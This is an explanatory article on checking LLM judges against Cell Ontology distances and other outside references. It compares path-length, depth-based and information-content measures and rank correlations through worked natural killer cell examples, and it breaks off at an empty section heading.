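# Checking LLM judges against ontology distance and other outside references

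## What is being tested when an LLM judge is checked against an ontology?

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to grade the outputs of other systems, usually other language models. The practice has spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four computational-linguistics conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers published before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025.

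Anyone who relies on such a judge has to show that its grades are meaningful. One way is to compare them with distances in an ontology, a curated set of defined concepts linked by relations, chiefly "is a kind of". If the judge gives high scores to answers close to the correct concept and low scores to distant ones, researchers count this as evidence for the judge. The strength of this evidence depends on several assumptions, and the comparison tests only one of them.

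### What the judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a general definition:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to be graded, $C$ is the context around it (mostly the prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $P_{LLM}$ is the model, which generates the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ word by word. The evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two answers, or a choice from several options. Studies that aim to measure a correlation usually use scores, with ranges such as 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10, or 0 to 100.

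For a factual question, $x$ and $C$ together normally contain the question and the answer, and often a reference answer and a rubric (a written guide to what earns each score). *SC-Arena* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models in single-cell biology, also gives the judge passages from biological databases, and the judge returns a whole number from 0 to 5. The reference answer can matter more than the rest of the prompt. *RAVEL* (2026), a project on evaluating text that language models write, removed parts of the judge's prompt and measured how often the judge's preferences still matched those of trained human raters. A good reference answer made the largest difference, 36% on the end-to-end writing task.

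An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why someone would want to use a language model to judge answers. A model receives a list of genes from a human cell, ranked by how active they are, and must name the cell type. The correct label is "CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell, human". Natural killer cells are white blood cells that can kill other cells without prior activation, and CD16 and CD56 are surface proteins that help distinguish their subtypes. The model answers "Natural Killer (NK) Cell".

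A program that checks for an exact match gives this answer zero, as it would give "neuron" or an empty line. It would also give zero to "CD16+CD56+ NK cell", another name for the correct type according to the entry *CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell* in ZFIN, a zebrafish database that republishes cell-type definitions.

Looser text matching gives partial credit, but only for shared wording. The standard measures BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. Zhao and colleagues point out that "CD8 T cell, NK cell, B cell" can therefore score well against the label "T cell". In the natural killer example, the answer "CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell" would be wrong about both proteins, but with hyphenated words split it would share five of the label's eight words, while plain "natural killer cell" would share three.

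An LLM judge can handle the synonym, and it can also give partial credit to an answer that names the right family of cells but not the subtype. Zhao and colleagues give 3 out of 5 as the typical score for such an answer. Another judge, or the same judge with another rubric, might return 2 or 4, and we can't tell from the scores alone which to choose.

### Evaluating the grader

Meta-evaluation means evaluating a grader rather than the systems it grades. The two are easy to confuse because a low average score can come from a weak system or a harsh judge. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), meta-evaluation typically involves comparing the grader's judgments with human ones and testing for known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first.

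Many papers skip it. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated an LLM judge against human evaluation. If that figure and the 46% have the same base, roughly a third of the papers with a judge checked it in this way. (Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers, and did some meta-evaluation of their own: on 110 papers that people also annotated, the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge.)

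Researchers check an LLM judge by comparing its scores with an outside reference, which is a measurement they obtain without the judge. The four kinds in use are human ratings, other LLM judges, checks a program can run, and structured distances. Zhao and colleagues used all four on a single judge.

Human ratings are the most common outside reference. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about groups of people, experts blindly scored 100 responses, and the researchers correlated their scores with those of three candidate judges. The correlations were 0.76, 0.71 and 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The judge with the highest correlation became the benchmark's main grader. Other researchers check whether the judge and humans rank whole systems in the same order, prefer the same answer in a pair, or assign the same label; *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge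 Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists examples of each.

Human ratings take expert time. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a six-stage procedure for an AI dental hygiene coach largely so that experts would have less to grade, and did not carry out the expert stage. Human ratings also leave open how consistent the raters are, and whether a good overall correlation extends to particular qualities. In the papers Yang and colleagues analysed, agreement between judges and humans collapsed on narrow criteria such as fluency. A good result for one judge also does not transfer to another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the well-known early studies, which found capable models useful as judges, do not directly establish that smaller, locally run models are reliable.

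Comparing a judge with a second LLM judge takes far less work, since it requires only another run over the same answers. But DeShong and colleagues warn that two judges can agree and both be inaccurate, for instance because they share a bias. Agreement between two runs of the same judge is even weaker evidence of accuracy. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

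Some properties can be checked without judgment. When a model has to list the genes typical of a cell type, a program can count how many of them appear in a database of known marker genes. Such a check takes some programming to set up and almost no work afterwards, and it returns the same result every time. It does not cover anything the program does not count, such as whether an explanation makes sense. DeShong and colleagues go further, using code for checks against a known truth and the judge only for what a rubric can define.

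Structured distances combine expert judgment with automatic measurement. Experts have already arranged the concepts of a field, and a program measures how far apart two of them are. The laborious part, building the structure, is done before the study begins, so researchers only have to match each free-text answer to a concept identifier, a step called grounding. This kind of reference leaves open how to handle answers that match no concept, and whether an answer's position in the structure determines its quality.

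### The Cell Ontology and its relatives

The natural killer example uses the Cell Ontology, which was first released in 2004. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, count 3,228 terms and 3,205 synonyms in the December 2025 release. Each term has a permanent identifier, a written definition and relations to other terms. The ontology's main purpose is to let laboratories label their data consistently. CELLxGENE, a large public database of single-cell measurements, requires a Cell Ontology term for the cell types in every dataset it accepts.

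The subtype's entry in celltype.info is *CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell, human*, while ZFIN's entry lacks the word "human". Both entries carry the identifier CL:0000939, so a program can treat them as the same concept although the strings differ.

For measuring distance, the relation that matters most is "is a kind of", which ontology builders write as *is-a*. The definitions in the example spell out a chain of such links:

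- The correct subtype is a kind of mature natural killer cell.
- A mature natural killer cell is a natural killer cell that has finished developing, as ZFIN's entry *mature natural killer cell* defines it.
- A natural killer cell is a kind of lymphocyte, according to ZFIN's entry *natural killer cell*.

The model's answer, "natural killer cell", therefore lies two *is-a* links above the correct concept.

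These links form a hierarchy from general to specific, in which a term can have several parents. One type of cell in the lung's air sacs, for example, falls under both "alveolar epithelial cell" (by location) and "cuboidal epithelial cell" (by shape). This structure is called a directed acyclic graph because every link points one way and following the links never leads back to the starting point. *Improving atlas-scale single-cell annotation models with hierarchical cross-entropy loss* uses the Cell Ontology with cell types as the nodes and *is-a* relations as the edges, and cautions that curators are still revising its structure. Tan and colleagues report more than 1,000 new cell types since 2019 and about one release a month. Two studies that use different releases may therefore measure different distances between the same two cell types.

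Other fields have comparable resources. SNOMED CT, listed by the health-data standards body HL7 (2025), is a clinical terminology with logic-based definitions arranged in hierarchies. The US National Library of Medicine (2026) describes it as a common language for recording and retrieving clinical data across specialties. Mondo reconciles 21 earlier disease resources into more than 25,000 concepts (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, 2025, *Mondo*). WordNet, which covers ordinary English, groups words into sets of synonyms and connects the sets by relations of meaning (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Its nouns run from general to specific, with "dog" and "cat" both somewhere below "mammal". WordNet is more a dictionary-like database than an ontology in the strict sense, and Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, point out that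 it was not designed as a hierarchy of types for AI systems.

### The argument from distance to trust

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred answers, each with a score from the judge and a distance from the correct concept. The researcher computes the correlation between the two, finds that it is high, and concludes that the judge can be trusted. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

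1. The distance is obtained independently of the judge.
2. A shorter distance means a better answer.
3. The judge's scores follow the distance, so that answers closer to the correct concept get higher scores.
4. What holds for the tested answers holds for the rest.

Therefore the judge's scores measure answer quality.

The conclusion is a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is meant to measure. This claim is much stronger than "the scores agree with the ontology", and it follows from that agreement only with premise (2). In published work, that premise can be as short as one word. Zhao and colleagues introduce the ontology distance as a "proxy" for biological relatedness, then use it as a proxy for correctness in their worked example.

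An argument from expert ratings has the same form, with "rating" in place of "distance". There the first two premises are part of the study's design, since the experts grade without seeing the judge's scores and the researchers ask them directly how good each answer is. The curators of the Cell Ontology arranged cell types and were not asked to grade answers, so the researcher has to infer a grade from the arrangement.

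The correlation tests only premise (3). It is calculated from one score and one distance for each answer. It would be perfect if someone had produced the scores by reversing the sign of the distances, even though premise (1) would then be false. It would also be high if the ontology had a whole family of cells in the wrong place and the judge's scores reproduced the mistake, which would count against premise (2). Answers that never received a distance are left out of the calculation, so the result cannot show how the judge would have scored them, which is a matter for premise (4). Evidence for these three premises has to come from outside the calculation: the text of the judge's prompt, what biologists know about the cells, and a record of which answers entered the test and which dropped out.

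A low correlation is just as hard to interpret on its own, because either the judge or the ontology distance may be a poor measure of an answer's correctness.

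## How is the distance between two answers measured?

Once both answers have concept identifiers, a program can compute the distance between them from the ontology. Researchers use several formulas, and two formulas can rank the same wrong answers in opposite orders. The choice of formula therefore affects any correlation with a judge's scores.

### Counting links

The simplest measure is path length. Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989), in *Development and Application of a Metric on Semantic Nets*, defined the distance between two concepts as the number of *is-a* links on the shortest path between them:

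$$d(a,b) = \min_{\pi \in P(a,b)} |\pi|$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two concepts, $P(a,b)$ is the set of paths between them, and $|\pi|$ is the number of links on a path $\pi$. This distance is a metric in the mathematical sense. It is zero only between a concept and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third concept never makes it shorter.

The second property, symmetry, matters for grading. If the correct concept is a subtype and the answer is its grandparent, the distance is 2, and it is still 2 if the two are swapped. Yet the first answer leaves out detail, while the second adds detail that may be false. All the other formulas below are also symmetric.

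In a hierarchy where every concept has one parent, only one direct path connects any two concepts. The Cell Ontology allows several parents, and an extra parent can create a shorter path. Its June 2022 release has an example among regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. A "naive regulatory T cell" (one that has not yet met its target) is a kind of "naive T cell", and a "memory regulatory T cell" is a kind of "memory T cell". Both of those parents are kinds of "mature T cell", so the path between the two regulatory cells through "mature T cell" has 4 links. But the two cells also share a parent, "CD4-positive, CD25-positive, alpha-beta regulatory T cell", and the path through it has only 2.

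That shortcut makes biological sense because both cells are regulatory. But path length doesn't reflect an explicit rule in the same release that naive and memory T cells are disjoint, meaning no cell can be both.

Other shortcuts are harder to defend. The melanocyte has "pigment cell" and the very broad "somatic cell" as parents. "Neural cell" also sits directly under "somatic cell", so a melanocyte is 2 links from a neural cell, the same distance as between the two regulatory T cells.

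A program can also find shortcuts that run downwards. The osteoclast, a cell that breaks down bone, is a kind of "myeloid leukocyte" (a group of white blood cells) and also a kind of "bone cell". If the program may follow links in any order, it can go from "myeloid leukocyte" down to "osteoclast" and up to "bone cell", which again takes 2 links. Many researchers rule this out by requiring the path to go up from both concepts to a shared ancestor:

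$$d_{anc}(a,b) = \min_{c \in A(a) \cap A(b)} \left[\ell(a,c) + \ell(b,c)\right]$$

Here $A(a)$ is the set containing $a$ and all its ancestors, $A(b)$ is the same for $b$, and $\ell(a,c)$ is the smallest number of links from $a$ up to $c$. This rule excludes the path through the shared child, so the distance between "myeloid leukocyte" and "bone cell" grows. Two studies can therefore both report "shortest path" but measure distance differently.

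### Three wrong answers to one question

The natural killer example needs only a small part of the ontology:

```
lymphocyte
├── B cell
└── innate lymphoid cell
    └── group 1 innate lymphoid cell
        └── natural killer cell
            └── mature natural killer cell
                ├── CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell
                └── CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell
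```

The correct answer is again the CD16-positive subtype, CL:0000939. celltype.info's *CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell, human* lists the other subtype under the same parent, "mature natural killer cell", CL:0000824. Higher up, in the June 2022 release, "natural killer cell", CL:0000623, is a kind of "group 1 innate lymphoid cell". Innate lymphoid cells are lymphocytes without the highly specific receptors of B and T cells. celltype.info's *ILC1* lists "innate lymphoid cell" as the parent of the group 1 cells, and celltype.info's *ILC* lists "lymphocyte" as the parent of "innate lymphoid cell".

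Now take three answers that a model might give:

- **"Natural killer cell"** is true but too general. It lies 2 links up from the correct subtype.
- **"CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell"** is a wrong sibling. The path runs 1 link up to the shared parent and 1 link down, so the distance is again 2.
- **"B cell"** belongs to a different branch. The path runs 5 links up to "lymphocyte" and 1 link down, which makes 6.

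Path length separates the B cell from the other two answers, but it gives the same distance to the over-general answer, which is correct but incomplete, and the wrong sibling, which is false.

The distance of 6 is less certain than the two distances of 2. Ontobee, an ontology browser, shows "B cell" directly under "lymphocyte", but this comes from a list of terms borrowed by another ontology, and such lists can omit levels. The definition there begins with "a lymphocyte of B lineage", which suggests that there is a class between the two. Including that class would make the distance 7.

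The distance also depends on the version of the ontology. FANTOM5's *CL:0000623*, a page from a catalogue of gene activity in human and mouse samples, lists "natural killer cell" directly under "lymphocyte". If that link replaces the three above, the B cell is only 4 links from the correct answer.

### Path length in use

Bickmann, Sandmann and colleagues (2025), in *PuMA*, used a distance of this kind to test an atlas that links genes to cell types by how often biomedical articles mention them together. They took the 50 most characteristic genes of each reference cell type, looked up the top-ranked cell type for each gene, and measured how far it lay from the reference label in the July 2023 release of the Cell Ontology. Identical terms score 0. Each step to a parent or child adds 1, and a step to a sibling adds 2. A sibling is one step up and one step down, so the score is ordinary path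 length.

They chose the scale because they consider a broader class more reliable, and to have more in common with the reference, than a specialised class that is only partly related to it. The scale does favour a direct parent, which scores 1, over a sibling, which scores 2. It doesn't favour "natural killer cell" in the example, because the extra level, "mature natural killer cell", cancels the advantage.

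Bickmann and colleagues also combined their atlas with CellMarker 2, a hand-curated database, and kept the smaller of the two distances for each gene. Where both databases return a cell type, the combined distance can't be larger than either one alone, even if the second database is poor. A user who doesn't already know the right cell type can't tell which answer is closer, so this figure is best read as a limit on how closely the two databases together could match the right cell type.

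The example Bickmann and colleagues use to explain their score also shows a weakness of counting links, which can place very different cells as close together as similar ones. A corneocyte is a dead, flattened skin cell, and a platelet is a cell fragment that helps blood clot. Both are kinds of "anucleate cell" because neither has a nucleus, so the distance between them is 2, the same as between two subtypes of natural killer cell.

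### Measures that use depth

One response is to account for how deep in the hierarchy two concepts meet. A shared ancestor near the top, such as "somatic cell", is very general, while one near the bottom implies that the concepts have a lot in common.

Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed such a measure for comparing the meanings of verbs in machine translation:

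$$sim_{WP}(a,b) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_3}$$

Let $c$ be the deepest ancestor that $a$ and $b$ share. $N_1$ is the number of links from $a$ up to $c$, $N_2$ is the number from $b$ up to $c$, and $N_3$ is the depth of $c$, with the root of the hierarchy at depth 1. The result is a similarity, so a higher score means the concepts are closer, and identical concepts score 1. A concept with several parents can have several depths, so researchers have to choose whether to measure depth along the shortest or the longest route to the root.

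This example treats the fragment above as a complete hierarchy with "lymphocyte" as its root. For the over-general answer, the shared ancestor is "natural killer cell" itself, at depth 4, so $N_1 = 2$, $N_2 = 0$, $N_3 = 4$, and the similarity is $8/10 = 0.80$. For the wrong sibling, the shared ancestor is "mature natural killer cell", at depth 5, so $N_1 = N_2 = 1$, $N_3 = 5$, and the similarity is $10/12 = 0.83$. For the B cell, the similarity is $2/8 = 0.25$.

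The Wu-Palmer formula breaks the tie, but it scores the wrong sibling above the true, over-general answer. This order is the same wherever the fragment is cut off. If "lymphocyte" sits at depth $h$, the over-general answer scores $(h+3)/(h+4)$ and the sibling scores $(h+4)/(h+5)$, which is always larger. When two paths are equally long, the formula gives a higher score to the one with the deeper meeting point, and siblings meet one level below the grandparent.

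The absolute values do depend on where the hierarchy is cut off. Including four more levels above "lymphocyte" raises the B cell's similarity from 0.25 to 0.63, but raises the other two only to 0.89 and 0.90. A rule that counts anything above 0.6 as close, for example, would then include the B cell.

Leacock and Chodorow (1998), in *Combining Local Context and WordNet Similarity for Word Sense Identification*, used depth differently:

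$$sim_{LC}(a,b) = -\log \frac{N_p}{2D}$$

$N_p$ is the number of concepts on the shortest path, counting both ends, and $D$ is the maximum depth of the whole hierarchy. In the fragment, $D$ is 6. The over-general answer and the sibling each have three concepts on their path, so with logarithms to base 2 each scores $-\log_2(3/12) = 2$. The B cell has seven concepts on its path and scores 0.78.

$D$ is constant for any one hierarchy, so the formula only rescales path length. Longer paths always score lower, and paths of equal length score the same. In a study that uses a single ontology and compares only the order of answers, this measure and path length give the same result. The formula includes depth to make scores from different hierarchies comparable.

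### Measures that use information content

Depth is a rough guide to how specific a concept is, because curators divide some areas of an ontology much more finely than others. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, estimated specificity from how often a concept occurs:

$$IC(c) = -\log p(c), \qquad p(c) = \frac{freq(c)}{N}$$

$freq(c)$ is the number of times that $c$ or anything below it occurs in a dataset, $N$ is the total number of occurrences, and $p(c)$ is the resulting probability. An occurrence of "mature natural killer cell" also counts as an occurrence of "natural killer cell" and of "lymphocyte". A rare concept has a high information content, $IC$, while the root, which covers everything, has a probability of 1 and an $IC$ of 0.

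Three well-known measures use this quantity. In each, $c$ is the shared ancestor of $a$ and $b$ with the highest information content.

Resnik's similarity is the information content of that ancestor:

$$sim_{R}(a,b) = IC(c)$$

Lin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, divided what the two concepts share by what it takes to describe both:

$$sim_{L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,IC(c)}{IC(a) + IC(b)}$$

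Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, used a difference instead of a ratio, which gives a distance:

$$d_{JC}(a,b) = IC(a) + IC(b) - 2\,IC(c)$$

This is the simplest version of their formula. The full version can also weight each link by its depth, its type and the number of children the parent has.

All three need counts, which can come from very different sources. Suppose one researcher counts cells in a blood sample in which every lymphocyte has a label, and another counts mentions of lymphocytes in articles, where people mostly write "natural killer cell" and seldom name the subtype. The following numbers are invented so that the logarithms are whole numbers. Each concept's count includes everything below it in the ontology.

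| Concept | Labelled cells | $IC$ | Mentions in articles | $IC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lymphocyte | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| B cell | 256 | 2 | 256 | 2 |
| natural killer cell | 128 | 3 | 128 | 3 |
| mature natural killer cell | 128 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| CD16-positive subtype (correct) | 64 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| CD16-negative subtype (sibling) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

With the labelled cells, the Jiang-Conrath distance from the correct subtype to "natural killer cell" is $4 + 3 - 2 \times 3 = 1$. Half of the natural killer cells in the sample are of the correct subtype, so the answer is missing one bit of information (one yes-or-no question would settle it). The distance to the wrong sibling is $4 + 6 - 2 \times 3 = 4$, so the over-general answer is closer.

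With the article counts, the distance to "natural killer cell" is $7 + 3 - 2 \times 3 = 4$, because only one in sixteen mentions of natural killer cells refers to the correct subtype. The distance to the sibling is $7 + 8 - 2 \times 6 = 3$. The wrong sibling is now closer, although the formula and the ontology are the same.

Real article counts are uneven in this way. Bickmann and colleagues extracted gene and cell-type mentions from 9.8 million articles and scored them on a logarithmic scale, partly so that heavily studied terms such as "T cells" would not dominate less common ones. The scaling affects their ranking of genes and cell types, not their ontology distance, but the same imbalance affects any information content calculated from the literature.

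Resnik's measure also ignores how far the answers lie below their shared ancestor, so "mature natural killer cell", which is true of the correct subtype, gets the same similarity as the wrong sibling (3 with the labelled cells, 6 with the articles). The measure has no fixed top score, because the similarity of a concept to itself is its own information content. An exactly right answer of "B cell" to a question about B cells scores 2, less than the wrong sibling scores on the natural killer question. This would distort a correlation that pools many questions. Lin's measure and the Jiang-Conrath distance avoid this problem because identical concepts always have a Lin similarity of 1 and a Jiang-Conrath distance of 0.

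### The three-level agreement score

Studies of cell-type labelling often use a much coarser agreement score, which is 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a mismatch. Hou and Ji (2024) introduced this score when they tested GPT-4 on the task. Later researchers have kept the three numbers but define a partial match differently.

In *scHilda* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model names cell types with help from a database of biological relations. The scoring gives full credit for the same term or an exact synonym, half credit for two terms that "share a direct parent node or are sibling nodes", such as CD4+ and CD8+ T cells, and no credit for terms from different major lineages. Two terms with the same direct parent are siblings, so the two conditions for half credit are the same.

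Under these rules, the wrong natural killer subtype earns 0.5. The answer "natural killer cell" fits none of the three levels, because it isn't the correct term, doesn't share a direct parent with it, and doesn't come from another lineage. Someone has to choose its score, and either 0.5 or 0 would be defensible. Even "mature natural killer cell" earns half credit only if "share a direct parent" is meant to cover a parent and its own child.

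Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the middle level more broadly in *CellTypeAgent*, a system that checks a language model's suggestions against gene-expression data. They map both the answer and the reference label to a Cell Ontology term and to a broad cell type. An answer gets half credit if its broad type is the same as the correct one or hierarchically related to it, as with "fibroblast" for "stromal cell". If the broad type is "natural killer cell", the over-general answer and the wrong sibling both earn 0.5, and "B cell" earns 0.

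The score for a whole dataset is the average:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} s_d$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of answers, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is its size, and $s_d$ is the score of answer $d$. An average of 0.5 can mean that every answer was partly right, or that half were exactly right and the rest were wrong.

Chen and colleagues also extended the score to samples that mix two cell types, so the correct answer is a pair. They match the predicted types to the true ones to get the highest total score, then take the mean. If the sample contains A and B, an answer that names A and a near relative of B gets $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. An answer that names only B gets 0.5. Free-text answers often list several possibilities, and none of the pairwise formulas above covers lists.

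A three-level score is easy to explain and doesn't depend on counts or on the exact number of levels between two cells. It also produces many ties, which affect how a rank correlation can be computed.

### The same answers in a different order

The table shows the three wrong answers under each measure. The depth-based values treat "lymphocyte" as the root, and the information-content values use the invented counts above.

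| Measure | "Natural killer cell" | Wrong sibling | "B cell" | Closer of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length, PuMA score (distance) | 2 | 2 | 6 | tie |
| Leacock-Chodorow (similarity) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.78 | tie |
| Wu-Palmer (similarity) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.25 | wrong sibling |
| Resnik, labelled cells (similarity) | 3 | 3 | 0 | tie |
| Resnik, articles (similarity) | 3 | 6 | 0 | wrong sibling |
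| Lin, labelled cells (similarity) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0 | over-general answer |
| Lin, articles (similarity) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | wrong sibling |
| Jiang-Conrath, labelled cells (distance) | 1 | 4 | 6 | over-general answer |
| Jiang-Conrath, articles (distance) | 4 | 3 | 9 | wrong sibling |
| Agreement score, Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | tie |

Every measure ranks the B cell last. The measures differ only on the two near misses, where a grader is also hardest to check by eye. Suppose an LLM judge gives "natural killer cell" 3 out of 5 and the wrong sibling 1 out of 5. These scores match the order from Lin's measure with the labelled cells and reverse the order from Wu-Palmer. A second judge that gave 1 and 3 would match Wu-Palmer instead. Which judge looks better therefore depends on the formula the researcher picked, and path length can't separate them.

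## How is the rank correlation computed, and what can move it?

Each answer has a score from the judge and a distance from the correct concept. The rank correlation between the two runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely they put the answers in the same order. It depends on the judge, but also on which answers are in the sample, how many tie, and whether the researcher averages anything before computing it.

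### Spearman's rho

The usual choice is Spearman's rho, written $\rho$. The researcher replaces each value by its rank and then calculates an ordinary correlation between the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(S_i - \bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}}$$

$R_i$ is the rank of answer $i$ by closeness to the correct concept, $S_i$ is its rank by the judge's score, and the bars mark averages. The same formula with raw values in place of ranks gives Pearson's $r$, which measures how close the points are to a straight line. Tied answers each get the average of the positions they occupy, so three answers tied for positions 6, 7 and 8 all get rank 7.

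A good answer has a high score but a short distance, so a good judge would produce a correlation near -1. Negating every distance turns this into a correlation near 1, which is easier to read. Similarity measures such as Wu-Palmer are already higher for better answers, so they don't need to be negated.

The table shows eight invented answers and two invented judges. Rank 8 is the best.

| Distance | Rank by closeness | Judge A | Rank | Judge B | Rank |
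|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

For judge A, $\rho = 37.75/\sqrt{41.5 \times 39} = 0.94$. For judge B, $\rho = 30/\sqrt{41.5 \times 30} = 0.85$.

Judge B only separates near answers from far ones. It gives the full score of 5 to both the exact answer and an answer four links away, and would also give a 5 to the correct natural killer subtype, the over-general "natural killer cell" and the wrong sibling. Its rank correlation is still within 0.09 of judge A's, because ranking this sample is mostly a matter of separating near answers from far ones.

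Many textbooks give a shortcut, $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an answer's two ranks and $n$ is the number of answers. It is correct only when no answers tie. For judge B it gives 0.86 instead of 0.85, and the error can be larger when more answers tie.

### Kendall's tau-b

Kendall's tau-b compares the answers two at a time. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, report it alongside Spearman's rho to account for ties:

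$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_s)(C + D + T_d)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the judge's scores and the reference, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $T_s$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the scores, and $T_d$ is the number that tie only in the reference, here the distance. Pairs that tie in both are left out.

Eight answers form 28 pairs. Judge A puts 22 pairs in the right order and none in the wrong order. Another 5 tie only in its scores and 1 ties only in distance, so $\tau_b = 22/\sqrt{27 \times 23} = 0.88$. Judge B puts 15 pairs in the right order and none in the wrong order. Another 12 tie only in its scores and 1 ties in both scores and distance, so $\tau_b = 15/\sqrt{27 \times 15} = 0.75$.

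The gap between the judges is now 0.14. The pair counts also show why, since judge B never reverses two answers but leaves almost half the pairs undecided. *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018) recommends Kendall's tau for small datasets with many tied ranks. Tau-b is lower than rho for both judges here, so a tau-b from one study is not directly comparable with a rho from another.

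### Calibration and pass marks

If all of judge A's scores are halved, so that 5 becomes 2.5, the ranks stay the same, and so do both coefficients. But the average score falls from 2.75 to about 1.4, and if 3 is the pass mark, the number of passing answers falls from five to zero.

Rho stays the same if the scores change but their order and ties do not. A high rho therefore can't show whether a score of 3 matches the rubric's definition, where the pass mark should be, or how much better one system is than another.

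The last of these came up in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026). A decompiler reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and a language model can then make the result more readable. One person, who did not know the researchers' hypotheses, rated 20 pairs of raw and refined code. For overall usefulness, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human's, but the improvement from raw to refined code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. The correlation alone would not have shown this difference. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the raw code. Neither the judge nor the single rater had been validated, so it is unclear which was closer to the truth.

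### The spread of distances

The choice of answers can affect rho as much as the choice of judge. Removing the three farthest answers from the example lowers judge A's rho from 0.94 to 0.74. It leaves judge B's rho undefined, because all five of B's remaining scores are 5 and the denominator is zero. Keeping only the two nearest and the two farthest answers gives both judges a rho of 0.89.

The first effect is called range restriction, where a correlation usually shrinks because the sample covers only a narrow part of the scale. A study of strong models, whose mistakes are mostly near misses, can therefore report a lower rho than a study that includes a weak model with many absurd answers, even if both use the same judge. The higher rho in the second study doesn't mean the judge is better at grading near misses.

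*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports an extreme case, using questions from Japan's national school assessment. GPT-4o graded several models' open-ended answers, and the researchers correlated each model's accuracy under GPT-4o's grades with its accuracy under two people's grades. Pearson's $r$ was 0.90 for science, 0.60 for mathematics and about 0 for Japanese. For Japanese, it fell to -0.60 when the researchers left out the open-weight models.

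The near-zero correlation for Japanese is poor evidence against GPT-4o as a judge, because the human-graded accuracies varied so little. They were all near 25%, there were only four open-ended Japanese questions, and GPT-4o gave some models 0%. The researchers name all three as likely reasons for the weak result. GPT-4o may well still be worse at grading Japanese.

### Ties on a 0-5 scale

A judge that returns whole numbers from 0 to 5 has only six possible scores, so a few hundred answers produce thousands of tied pairs. This alone does little harm. If a judge spreads a large number of answers evenly over $k$ scores, and the reference has no ties, the highest possible rho is

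$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

The limit is 0.99 for six scores, 0.94 for three and 0.87 for two. The limit for two scores explains how judge B could do so well.

Uneven use of the scale lowers the limit on rho much more. If a judge gives one score to a share $p$ of the answers and a second score to the rest, the limit is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. With 90% of the answers at the top score, rho can't exceed 0.52, even if the other 10% are the farthest answers. The limits are different when the reference also has ties, as path length and the three-level agreement score do. If the judge and the reference divide the answers into the same groups in the same order, rho can still reach 1.

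Judges give many responses similar scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated single responses from 1 to 10. The responses that people had preferred often scored above 8, and the ones they had rejected scored only slightly lower. The researchers also collected ten ratings of each response, and at least one in five of those ratings differed from the most frequent one. When most responses score within a point or two of each other, random one-point changes can reorder many of them.

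A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that overall agreement between people and judges was strongest on 0-5 and weakest on 0-10, although the pattern varied between benchmarks. It measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, so the result may not carry over to rho.

### Pooling questions and systems

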